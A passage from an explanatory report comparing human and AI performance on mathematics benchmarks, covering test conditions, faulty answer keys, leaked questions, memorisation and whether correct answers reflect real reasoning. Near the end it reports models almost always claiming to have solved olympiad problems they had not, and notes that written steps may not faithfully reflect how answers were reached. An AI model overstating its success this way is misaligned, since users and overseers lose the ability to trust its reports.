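The last comparison is the least reliable. Only about three contest questions came from the middle tier, so each is worth about 13 points in the reweighted score, compared with 2.5 for a research-level question. Epoch AI also suspects that the contest's easier questions were unusually easy for their tiers. If this inflated the teams' score as much as the model's, the average team would have scored about 15% on the full benchmark, and o4-mini would be slightly ahead again.

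The first comparison isn't strong evidence either, since o4-mini beat the average team by less than one question. Epoch AI's own interpretation, that the model and the teams were roughly equal, is the most defensible.

Some of the contest's questions may also have been faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The contest drew its questions from a version released more than a year before that update. Models have since far surpassed o4-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, a set of even harder problems that wasn't part of the contest.

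### Five teams on Soohak

The human trial in *Soohak* (May 2026) had more questions and a wider mix of people. Five teams of five attempted 79 problems, 49 from a calibration set and 30 from the benchmark's Challenge set of graduate-level and near-research mathematics. They had a nominal four and a half hours and could use programming environments, algebra software and web search, but no language models. The organisers paid participants $340. Each model got one attempt at the same problems, and only final answers counted for both people and models.

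One team had computer science students with olympiad experience. Three had mathematics students, one with two IMO gold medallists, one with a silver medallist and one with more of a programming background. The fifth had researchers with doctorates in mathematics and computer science.

The team with the silver medallist did best, with 30 correct answers (38%). The team with two gold medallists got 25 (32%). Several models beat the best team. The five teams' combined score, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, was 50.6%. Only Google's Gemini 3 Pro exceeded that, with 60.8%.

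The time limit probably held the teams back a great deal, though. A team of five had four and a half hours for 79 problems, which is about 17 minutes of one person's time per problem. The best team attempted only 38 of the 79, so it couldn't have scored more than 48%.

That team was right on 79% of the problems it attempted, against Gemini 3 Pro's 61% over the whole set, though the comparison isn't fair because the team could choose its problems. People tended to skip long questions full of notation even when they weren't especially hard, while models put in similar effort regardless of length. Still, the figures mean that much of the model's lead came from attempting more problems, and a longer session might have narrowed it. The team with two gold medallists attempted more problems, 44, but was right on only 57% of them. Its members had mostly worked in parallel, whereas the winning team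 divided up the work and checked one another's answers.

The time limit may also have affected which people scored highest. *Soohak* says the researchers scored lower because the short contest favours quick solutions and its range of subjects makes it harder to benefit from knowing one deeply. The ranking could well be different if people had a week per problem.

The human teams' sessions weren't fully standardised, and people in a shared room seemed more engaged than those who worked apart. The models had a default budget of 16,384 tokens per question. On the full Challenge set, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B solved 18.5% of the problems in at least one of three attempts. With more reasoning effort and five times the budget, it solved 29.7%. There is no obvious way to convert tokens into human minutes, so it is unclear whether the people or the models had the tighter limit.

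No scores on these 79 problems were found for the leading models of late 2026. They would very probably have a larger lead.

### Time, tools and repeated attempts

A time limit hurts some people much more than others. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei estimates that top solvers need about one minute for a MATH problem, ten for an AIME problem and 100 for an olympiad problem. At that speed, a medallist would finish the 20 MATH problems in 20 minutes and have 40 minutes left to check them. A student who needed five minutes for each problem would finish only 12 in the hour. So the one-hour limit may have lowered the 40% score much more than the 90% scores.

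Models have sometimes had far more time than people. According to Popular Science, Google's silver-medal result on the 2024 olympiad took two to three days of computation, while contestants had four and a half hours per session. By 2025, models no longer had that advantage. On FrontierMath, o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered Epoch AI's survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

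Tools are easier to match, because people and models can both be tested with or without them. A calculator might have prevented the medallist's two arithmetic errors on MATH, and running code can help a model avoid the same kind of error. Epoch AI's current FrontierMath set-up lets models run Python. The contest teams had similar tools but could also search the web.

The number of attempts can make a gap nearly vanish or more than triple it. If a solver is right with probability $p$ each time, and the attempts are independent, then

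$$P(\text{at least one of } k \text{ right}) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all } k \text{ right}) = p^k.$$

If a person scores 90% with one attempt per problem and a model scores 99.4%, both would score almost 100% with four attempts ($k = 4$) when one success is enough. If all four attempts have to be right, the person drops to 66% and the model only to 98%. The gap is 9 points with one attempt, almost nothing under the lenient rule and 32 points under the strict one. These figures assume independent attempts, but someone who misunderstands a problem will probably do so again, so the choice of rule would change real scores less.

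In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on many kinds of simple tasks, grouped into families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. They scored 100% when one success in four was enough, but averaged 85.8% when all four had to be right. Most of the wrong answers involved images, so written mathematics would probably show a smaller drop.

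People can benefit from extra attempts too. Scientific American likened a model that submits the best of several olympiad solutions to a group of students who pool their answers. That complaint applies much less to FrontierMath and *Soohak*, where the people worked in teams and could also pool their answers.

### Prompts, software and computing cost

Researchers also have to choose how to run the model. Changing only the prompt raised GPT-4's score on MATH from 15.1% to 47.7%, and the software around a model can matter just as much. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two scores for OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath, 32% from OpenAI and 11% from Epoch AI. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software, more computation or a different set of questions. Epoch AI puts the most informative human baseline for the whole benchmark between 30% and 50%. o3-mini would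 fall just inside that range by OpenAI's score but far below it by Epoch AI's.

This problem remains with better models. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-3 when tested with the standard software of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, and 99.9% when tested with an adapter for the provider's own system.

More computation can improve a score, sometimes at a steep price. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours each for ten research problems, with no human input. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, so the two extra problems cost over $900 each. Reporting only the nine solutions or only the $36 cost would make AI look more capable or cheaper than either system was.

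In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of their 68 open problems, and four other models solved none. They cite a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that in AI mathematics "successes are announced and failures are not." Unless failures are reported too, readers can't calculate a model's success rate or compare it with that of people or other models.

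### What benchmark papers leave out

Few benchmark papers give enough detail to check whether people and models were tested under like conditions. No comparable audit of mathematics benchmarks was found, but *HumanVQA* audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Only one of the 49 papers with a human baseline mentioned a time limit, and 28 didn't give the number of participants. *HumanVQA* notes that the missing details don't prove the human trials were careless, since a careful trial can also be badly documented.

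They then measured how much such details matter. In their main experiment, 120 people answered questions about 960 images. Some saw the image for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and the question appeared either before the image or only after it. The online participants' accuracy ranged from 66.9% with 80 milliseconds of viewing and the question afterwards to 81.0% with unlimited viewing and the question first. Of 20 models, 13 beat people under the first of these conditions and 6 under the second.

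The size of that effect doesn't apply to algebra, where people get far longer than 80 milliseconds, but a mathematics score still can't be interpreted without knowing how long people had.

Existing checklists would help if more researchers followed them. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, list 46 criteria for a good benchmark, including a human score and the score from random answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, covers human testing in more detail. Researchers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, recruitment and resources, and any differences between their test and the model's. If researchers summarise the human results differently from the model's, for instance by using the best person's score instead of the mean, they should justify that choice.

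The MATH study covers most of that list. AGIEval's human figures for AQuA fall at the first item, because there were no participants.

### Which conditions are fair

The right test conditions depend on the purpose of the comparison. Models arguably needn't share human limits at all, because their speed, memory and ability to try again are real advantages. People consider calculators better at arithmetic without slowing them to human speed. Tao wrote in 2025 that AI capability isn't a single quantity and can vary by orders of magnitude with the resources and help a system gets.

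If the question is whether people or models can solve these problems at all, both should be tested under generous conditions. People should get enough time and a calculator, models should get enough computation, and each should give one final answer. On MATH, the two would probably score about the same, since Hendrycks and colleagues expected that an expert with enough time could in theory get everything right. The main advantages models have on MATH over people who are strong at mathematics are that they work faster and make fewer careless mistakes.

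To compare reasoning alone, one could also remove differences in knowledge, as Epoch AI did when it matched its questions to the experts taking part. Epoch AI accepted that this favoured people. Without this matching, it thought models were very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark in 2025, because no person knows all the fields it covers. Differences in knowledge matter less for school mathematics, as most strong contestants know all the methods they need.

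People and models don't need equal time limits if the comparison is about cost. A buyer wants to know how much a correct answer costs from each, including failed attempts and checking. A system can then use a thousand attempts, as long as the price includes all of them and the system can pick out the right answer without the answer key.

A test of whether a model could *replace* a person should match the conditions of the actual job. An engineer has a computer, can ask colleagues and may get several days, so a score from an hour with pencil and paper is weak evidence of whether a model could take over. Consistency matters more than a best score, because an employer can't use a system that gets a routine calculation right only sometimes. Many people would also have AI available at work. Stanford HAI describes proposals for "centaur" evaluations, in which a person and a model solve tasks together.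 A company deciding whether to replace staff would need to compare the model with that pair as well as with a person alone. The human scores for MATH, AQuA and AGIEval all come from people working without AI.

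## Whether wrong answer keys and leaked questions distort the scores

A faulty benchmark distorts scores even when the test conditions match. Wrong answer keys usually lower a strong model's score, while leaked questions (contamination) usually raise it. Both problems can affect the same question if a model has memorised the key's wrong answer and gets credit for it.

### How researchers find faulty questions

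A program may mark an answer wrong even when the model made no mistake. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) allows for the possibility that the question or stored answer is defective, or that the program doesn't recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. Checking thousands of questions by hand would take a very long time, so researchers try to narrow down which ones to check.

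Vendrow and colleagues looked for faulty questions by giving each question to several leading models and reading every one that at least one model missed. If only the stored answer was wrong, they corrected it. If the question was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, they removed it. In one removed question, there are ten stalls of cows, but the owner then spreads 40 new cows over twenty stalls.

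| Test | Questions checked | Removed | Answer corrected | Share of models' errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU (its high-school mathematics questions) | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |

The errors that remained after cleaning were real mistakes by the models. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, missed 2 of the 274 remaining GSM8K questions and 1 of the 268 from MMLU. An October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 3 of the GSM8K questions and 21 of the MMLU questions. In a similar word problem, 67 classes of 66 pupils go on a trip in buses with 6 seats. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get exactly 737, then wrongly rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus.

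This method misses a faulty question if every model gives the stored answer, so its counts are lower bounds. Human corrections can be wrong too. When Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their MMLU questions with an earlier expert revision, the two differed on one question, where the expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for faulty questions in the pattern of models' results instead. Models that do well on the rest of a test should be more likely to get any given question right, so if strong models miss a question that weak ones get right, the question or its marking may be at fault. Truong and colleagues used this to pick the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed up to 84% of them as faulty. In GSM8K, an expert found 16 faulty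 questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

Stanford HAI cites this study for an error rate of 42% on GSM8K. That figure comes from the 50 suspicious questions, not the whole benchmark, and is probably a count mistaken for a percentage, since 42 out of 50 is 84%.

About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had some fault, and in about 28 of those the fault was in the marking program. One question asked for the total cost of 20 popsicles at \$0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at \$0.50, which is \$7, but the program rejected "\$7.00". Such faults can greatly change a model's ranking. Truong and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from last on GSM8K to second from the top after the benchmark was revised.

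Olympiad problems are harder for a program to mark. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge*, reviewed all 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad benchmark. They edited 647 and set aside 247 that a program can't mark fairly, such as those that ask for a proof or an estimate. One problem asked for the perimeter of a figure that was missing. GPT-5 responded by asking for the figure, and the judge model marked that response wrong.

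Ballon and colleagues then had two judge models mark the same answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians checked 100 of these. The problem or its stored answer was faulty in 14 cases. In the others, the older judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it treated two equal expressions as different.

One of the 14 asked for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ for which $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The stored answer lists only $(2, 1)$, $(3, 1)$ and their reversals, but $(9, 2)$ also works, because $18 - 1 = 17$ divides $81 + 4 = 85$. GPT-5 gave a complete description of the pairs, but the newer judge marked it wrong because its instructions were to treat the stored answer as correct.

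### How much wrong keys lower a score

Suppose that a share $e$ of the stored answers is wrong. A perfect solver disagrees with all of them and scores $1 - e$, so with 5% wrong keys the highest honest score is 95%. A solver who gets a share $a$ of the sound questions right, and never matches a wrong key, scores

$$S = a(1 - e).$$

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 95%, and one that solves 90% of them scores 85.5%. This slightly narrows the gap between the two, from 10 points to 9.5.

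Ambiguous questions cost less, because a solver may read them the way the author did. If the solver matches the stored answer on a share $m$ of the faulty questions, the score is

$$S = a(1 - e) + me.$$

The share of faulty questions in a benchmark can be much larger than the share of marks a good model loses to them. In the GSM8K sample, 27 of 300 questions (9%) were faulty, but cleaning the sample lowered the average number of errors per model only from 10.1 to 5.2. The models had therefore matched the stored answer on about 22 of the 27 faulty questions. A perfect solver who did the same would have scored about 98.4% on the original sample, rather than 91%.

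*ASyMOB* (2025) puts labelling and formatting errors in mathematics benchmarks at up to 5–10%. As *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* notes, reliable estimates of a benchmark's highest achievable score are rare, and none was found for MATH or MATH-500. MATH does contain some errors. Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, give the example

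$$\sqrt{3x + 6} = x + 2,$$

for which the stored answer is 1. Squaring both sides gives $x^2 + x - 2 = 0$, so $x$ is 1 or −2. Both values satisfy the original equation, and the problem asks for all solutions.

GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH-500. It was marked wrong on only three of the 500 questions, so wrong answer keys can't have lowered its score by more than 0.6 points. If 5% of the stored answers (25) were wrong, GPT-5 would have given the same wrong answer to at least 22 of those questions, which would be hard to explain without memorisation. Most likely, very few of MATH-500's stored answers are wrong.

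Harder benchmarks can contain many more errors. Digital Applied (2026) reports that when Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. Errors in such benchmarks are harder to catch because few people can check a research-level answer, whereas thousands of pupils and teachers have worked through old contest problems like those in MATH.

AQuA's keys are probably less reliable than MATH's. Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), who built the word-problem set *MathQA* from AQuA, found that AQuA contains many near-copies of problems, with slight changes to the story or the numbers. The crowdworkers who made these changes didn't always update the written solutions to match, which left some solutions wrong. Amini and colleagues don't say how many.

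They do classify about a third of AQuA's training questions as duplicates or "unsolvable", but this isn't an error rate either. The "unsolvable" questions included some that didn't suit their program because they had non-numeric answers or required the answer options. A person could easily solve many of these.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *CALC-X and CALCFORMERS*, discarded about 30% of MathQA because the calculation attached to the question didn't come within 5% of the correct option. Amini and colleagues' annotators had added those calculations to AQuA's questions, so the mismatches are weak evidence about the accuracy of AQuA's own answer key.

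Wrong keys on AQuA affect GPT-4's score of 74.0% but not the human average of 85, which comes from official exam scores. If 5% of the keys were wrong, GPT-4's true accuracy would have been $74.0/0.95 \approx 77.9\%$, still clearly below 85. About 13% of the keys would have to be wrong for GPT-4 to have matched the human average in 2023. That seems too many, though nobody has ruled it out. Wrong keys would also prevent a model that answers every question correctly from reaching AGIEval's "top" human figure of 100.

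### Near-copies of AQuA's test questions

A note recommending an article on leaked questions by Davis and Marcus (2025) compares a leaked test to an open-book exam in which the book contains the answers. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that models had scored above 80% on nearly all the pre-2025 benchmarks it examined, and asks whether their apparent reasoning ability often comes from earlier exposure to the questions. That is a reasonable worry about AQuA, public since 2017, and MATH, public since 2021.

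AQuA has a leak within its own files. Kadlčík and colleagues found that about 30% of the test questions and 25% of the development questions have near-duplicates in the training set. They compared the single words and neighbouring word pairs in two questions, and counted the questions as near-duplicates if the overlap, called the Jaccard similarity, was above 0.5:

$$J = \frac{\text{items in both questions}}{\text{items in either question}}.$$

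If two questions have 40 distinct items each and share 28, then $J = 28/52 \approx 0.54$, and the pair counts as near-duplicates. Ling and colleagues removed replicas by hand when they made AQuA, but many close variants evidently remained. A near-duplicate often has different numbers and so a different answer. Memorizing it then helps a model with the method, but the model still has to do the calculation.

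These near-copies can't explain a score near the top of the scale. Suppose a model gets all of that 30% right from memory. If its overall score is $S$, its accuracy on the remaining questions is

$$\frac{S - 0.30}{0.70}.$$

This lowers GPT-4's score from 74.0% to about 63%, so the leak could have raised it by as much as 11 points. A model that scored 97% would still have to answer about 96% of the questions without near-copies correctly. The calculation covers only AQuA's own training set, but many of the original questions came from the web, so a model's training data could have included them too.

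Leakage is worse in MathQA, because all its questions, including the test questions, come from AQuA's training set. A model trained on AQuA has therefore seen the whole MathQA test, and Kadlčík and colleagues dropped that test.

Models may also have memorized some contests. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem statement of a November 2023 contest. Ballon and colleagues point out that nobody could know this without the question sheet. GPT-5 gave the right answer anyway. This may have been a lucky guess, but memory of the contest is also plausible.

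### New questions like the old ones

Researchers can test for memorisation by writing new questions that need the same skills. GSM1k, for example, has 1,000 problems that imitate GSM8K. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), GSM1k's makers matched the two sets on how many people solve a question, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading model families lost little or nothing.

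The weaker models' scores fell by very different amounts from GSM8K to the new questions in GSM1k. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), which introduced GSM1k, Yi-6B-Chat fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while a DeepSeek coding model fell only from 41.9% to 40.9%. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization played a part. *Excess Separability* warns that the new questions might also be harder in some way that the matching missed, or that a model might just be used to GSM8K's style.

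*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) generates new versions of GSM8K questions by changing names and numbers. Across 50 sets of new questions, the small model Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, so a drop on one new set may be partly luck. Most models scored lower on the new questions than on the originals, but GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

Srivastava and colleagues tried something similar on MATH and found a much larger drop. They took the 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems that at least one of their models had solved and rewrote them as programs that produce new versions. GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the original problems, or 26.0% of all 5,000, but only 541, or 10.8%, when it also had to solve three new versions of each. Srivastava and colleagues call this 58% relative fall the "reasoning gap".

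The gap was nearly as large with a single new version, so the harsh standard of getting four versions right wasn't the main cause of the drop. The prompt probably mattered more, because GPT-4 had to answer without a chain of thought. Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompts to reduce the gap. With its best AGIEval prompt, GPT-4 scored 47.7% on MATH, compared with 26.0% here.

The new versions also weren't always as easy as the originals. One problem asks for the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN aren't next to each other after the letters are randomly shuffled. For a word of $n$ letters with two E's, the answer is $(n-2)/n$, so a longer word barely changes the difficulty. GPT-4 solved one of the three new versions of this problem. Another problem multiplies the results of two spinners, one with the numbers 2 to 5 and the other with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and asks for the probability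 that the product is a two-digit even number. The program that generates new versions can put five-digit numbers on the spinners and ask about ten-digit products. GPT-4 failed all three versions, but many people who solved the original by hand would fail those too.

### Changing the method, not just the numbers

A model could also memorise a method and use it where it no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with altered problems from MATH's hardest level. Twelve doctoral students each altered problems in two ways, changing the wording as little as possible. A "simple" alteration changed the answer but kept the method, while a "hard" one made the original method fail. After quality checks, there were 279 problems with both alterations, 164 from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. Models had to work without tools, because a short search program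 would have solved many of the problems.

| Model | Original | Simple alteration | Hard alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The scores of MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, show memorisation. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training set, but only 7.3% of simple alterations of those problems and 5.2% of the original problems from the test set. The three reasoning models at the top of the table did almost as well on the simple alterations as on the originals, so they weren't relying on memorised answers. o1-mini also did about equally well on original problems from the training set (93.9%) and the test set (94.8%),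 but this is weaker evidence because both sets are public and it could have been trained on either.

All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard alterations. Huang and colleagues attribute part of this drop to memorised methods. In one problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give presentations, and the chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The altered problem puts the presenters in order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore have the middle seat, which happens one time in three, so the answer is $1/12 \times 1/3 = 1/36$. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ignored the order and answered 1/12.

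The familiar problem sometimes misled the model, but the model still got this problem right in 10 of 20 attempts, and only about three of its ten mistakes were of this kind. Huang and colleagues estimated from 20 of o1-mini's errors that 40% came from memorised methods. With so few errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

The hard alterations also need more advanced mathematics, as Huang and colleagues intended, so even a solver with no memory of the originals should find them harder. People also make mistakes when a question looks like one they know, and the study has no human scores on the hard alterations, so it can't show whether models lose more accuracy than people do. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that many studies have shown models to match complex patterns without any true mathematical understanding. The scores in *MATH-Perturb*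 support that only weakly, because the best models still solved over three-quarters of the problems on which the old method fails. The models it tested date from early 2025 or before, and the leading models of late 2026 would very probably do better.

### Exams set after a model's training

A newly written exam is a simpler way to check for leaked questions, because a model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist when it was trained. The AIME suits this well because a new one appears every year and MATH includes older AIME questions at its hardest level. On the 2025 papers, the best models of that year scored above 95% on all but the hardest questions.

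GPT-5 could have trained on the 2025 AIME questions, since contestants sat the exam in February and the model came out in August. But Epoch AI found that it scored only 69% on the last two questions, which are the hardest. This suggests that it worked out its answers, because a model that had memorised the papers should have done as well on those questions as on the others. New contest questions can also resemble old ones, and a model that has seen thousands of past problems will know most of the standard methods. That is hardly an unfair advantage, since strong contestants prepare in the same way.

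Recall alone isn't enough for contests like these. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* finds that high-school contest problems require moderate knowledge, a lot of diligence and fairly long calculations. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 88% on Epoch AI's combined measure for such contests, compared with 85% for the previous best models.

Leaked questions are even less likely to explain other successes. The olympiad problems of 2025 and 2026 were newly set, and neither First Proof's research problems nor the Erdős unit distance conjecture had a published solution to memorise.

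Leakage is a poor explanation for the overall rise in scores, because models also improved on new contest problems, which are mostly harder than those in MATH. If they had gone from 6.9% on MATH in 2021 to 99.4% mainly by memorising it, they should have done badly on the new problems. New SAT and Gaokao papers could be used to check AGIEval's other questions in the same way.

Small leaks could still affect comparisons with the highest-scoring people. If leaks accounted for 2.4 points of GPT-5's 99.4% on MATH-500, its score without them would be 97%, which is too low to show that it beats the olympiad medallist who got 18 out of 20. It would still be far above the six students' mean of 71.7%.

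## Whether a correct final answer shows multi-step reasoning

Even when the answer key is right and the question is new, a correct answer doesn't show how the solver found it. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is an invalid step that gives the correct answer, 1/4. On AQuA, a solver can also guess or test each of the five options.

### What a correct answer can hide

How much this matters depends on how often bad reasoning leads to the right answer. Suppose that a model reasons validly on a share $v$ of the questions, and that on the rest it still gets the right answer with probability $g$. The share of its correct answers that rest on valid reasoning is then

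$$\frac{v}{v + (1-v)g}.$$

Blind guessing among AQuA's five options gives $g = 0.2$. ChatGPT's 31.9% on AQuA without written steps then corresponds to $v \approx 0.15$, so fewer than half of its correct answers would have come from reasoning. For GPT-4, which scored 74.0%, about 91% of correct answers would have come from reasoning.

Luck can't explain scores near 100%. Even if invalid reasoning gave the right answer half the time, a model that scored 99.4% would have to reason validly on about 98.8% of the questions. A bigger worry is that a model might use unproved shortcuts that nearly always work.

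The 2025 USAMO, the American national olympiad, has a good example. Its fifth problem is about the average

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\binom{n}{0}^k + \binom{n}{1}^k + \cdots + \binom{n}{n}^k\right).$$

Contestants must find every positive integer $k$ for which this average is an integer for all positive integers $n$. For $n = 2$ the average is $(2 + 2^k)/3$, which is an integer only when $k$ is even, so every odd $k$ is ruled out. A solver who then tries a few even values on small cases will correctly guess that they all work, and a program that checks only final answers would give that guess full marks. The hard part is proving that even values work for every $n$. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave this problem to eleven models and asked for proofs. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7.

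### How errors build up over many steps

A long solution offers many chances to go wrong. In the simplest model of this, a solution has $n$ steps, each is right with probability $r$ independently of the others, and a single wrong step spoils the answer:

$$P(\text{correct}) = r^n.$$

A solver with 95% accuracy per step has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten steps of a problem right. To raise that chance to 95%, it needs about 99.5% accuracy per step.

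Small gains in accuracy per step may partly explain why MATH scores rose so quickly. If every MATH problem took ten steps, a round number chosen for illustration, GPT-4's 47.7% would correspond to 92.9% accuracy per step, and o1's 94.8% to 99.5%. An improvement of less than 7 points per step would have nearly doubled the score.

Real steps aren't independent, especially when a model checks its work. If it finds and repairs a share $c$ of its wrong steps, the accuracy per step rises from $r$ to $r + (1-r)c$. With $r = 0.95$ and $c = 0.8$, accuracy per step rises to 99%, and the chance of getting ten steps right rises from 60% to about 90%. Checking helps less if the model has misunderstood the problem, because it will probably misunderstand it again when it checks.

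Errors also cluster in hard problems. Suppose a model never errs on half the problems and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 95%, but it solves about 67% of ten-step problems.

Kelly and colleagues measured how independent separate attempts at the simple tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* are. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered about 91.5% of prompts correctly on four out of four attempts. It actually did so for 97.5% of prompts, because it mostly failed the same ones every time.

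Results on different but closely related prompts were much closer to independent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got every attempt right in 80.5% of the groups of four related prompts, compared with the 77.4% predicted if results were independent. So a model that fails one prompt often gets a near-copy right. These were separate short tasks, though, and steps within one solution may depend on each other more strongly.

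### What writing out the steps does

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the largest GPT-2 model did worse on MATH when it wrote a full solution before giving its answer. Its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. The researchers suspected that mistakes early in a solution led to more mistakes later.

By 2023, writing out the steps helped a great deal. Zhong and colleagues found that a chain of thought raised GPT-4's score from 40.6% to 73.2% on AQuA and from 35.7% to 47.7% on MATH. They note that chat models can write out reasoning steps without being prompted to, so some of GPT-4's "direct" answers may also have included a chain of thought, and the true effect may be somewhat larger.

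The benefit of writing out steps depended on the model and the test. Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, fell from 26.4% to 22.1% on AQuA when it wrote out its steps. This fits the snowball explanation, since steps help only if most of them are right. GPT-4 gained 3.7 points on the multiple-choice Gaokao questions and lost 0.8 on the fill-in ones.

Language may also have affected the results. AGIEval includes one set of logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam in both Chinese and English. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 8.5 points higher on the English version and 1.3 points lower on the Chinese version. The questions require the same reasoning in both languages, so the effect of writing out steps can't depend only on how much reasoning a question needs.

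Extended reasoning still makes a big difference to some models. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its average reasoning fell from 6,616 tokens to 29. On tasks such as arithmetic, sorting and following exact rules, the share of prompt groups with no errors fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On tasks that mainly required looking at an image, it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

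These results show that the written steps affect the answer, but not that the steps are *faithful*, meaning that they accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Extra text might help by giving the model more computation, regardless of its content. A model might also reach an answer early and then write steps to justify it. One way to test for this is to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

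Models sometimes contradict their own steps. Kelly and colleagues used another model to classify wrong answers and found that 132 came from slips in simple text procedures. In 42 of these, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Petrov and colleagues describe a similar case on the USAMO problem about $k$, where the model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers work but put only 2 in its final box. They blame training that rewards a single boxed answer. Final-answer accuracy therefore underrates reasoning in some cases, as well as overrating it in others.

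Both examples are wrong answers. Zhong and colleagues also had experts rate ChatGPT's explanations, but only for 100 wrong answers per task. None of this work measured how often a correct answer follows steps that had no influence on it, which one would need to know to interpret a high score on MATH.

### Marking the whole argument

Grading proofs avoids part of this problem, because a marker can check whether the argument works and give little or no credit for a lucky answer. The grade still can't show how the model found its argument.

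Petrov and colleagues tested reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, each worth 7 points. Every model made four attempts at each problem. Each solution was marked by two people who had been in a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2 and o3-mini 0.9, even though o1 had scored 94.8% on MATH the year before.

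The USAMO is much harder than MATH, so the need for a proof isn't the only cause of this drop. But the errors suggest that proof was a large part of the difficulty. The models' algebra was generally good, and their most common fault was flawed logic. They called crucial steps "trivial", or checked a pattern on small cases and asserted that it always held. Generalizing from small cases often works when only the answer is graded.

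The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. This made the models' proofs hard to use, since someone had to check every one.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared answers and proofs at olympiad level. Their collection, IMO-Bench, includes 400 problems with short answers and 60 that require proofs; 30 of these are in an advanced set. Experts marked the proofs. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report results from MathArena, their platform for testing models on mathematics. The results include final-answer contests and proofs on the 2026 USAMO.

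| Model | Source | Final answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | IMO-Bench, 2025 | 67.9% | 11.4% |
| Grok 4 | IMO-Bench, 2025 | 73.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | IMO-Bench, 2025 | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO version) | IMO-Bench, 2025 | 80.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MathArena, 2026 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
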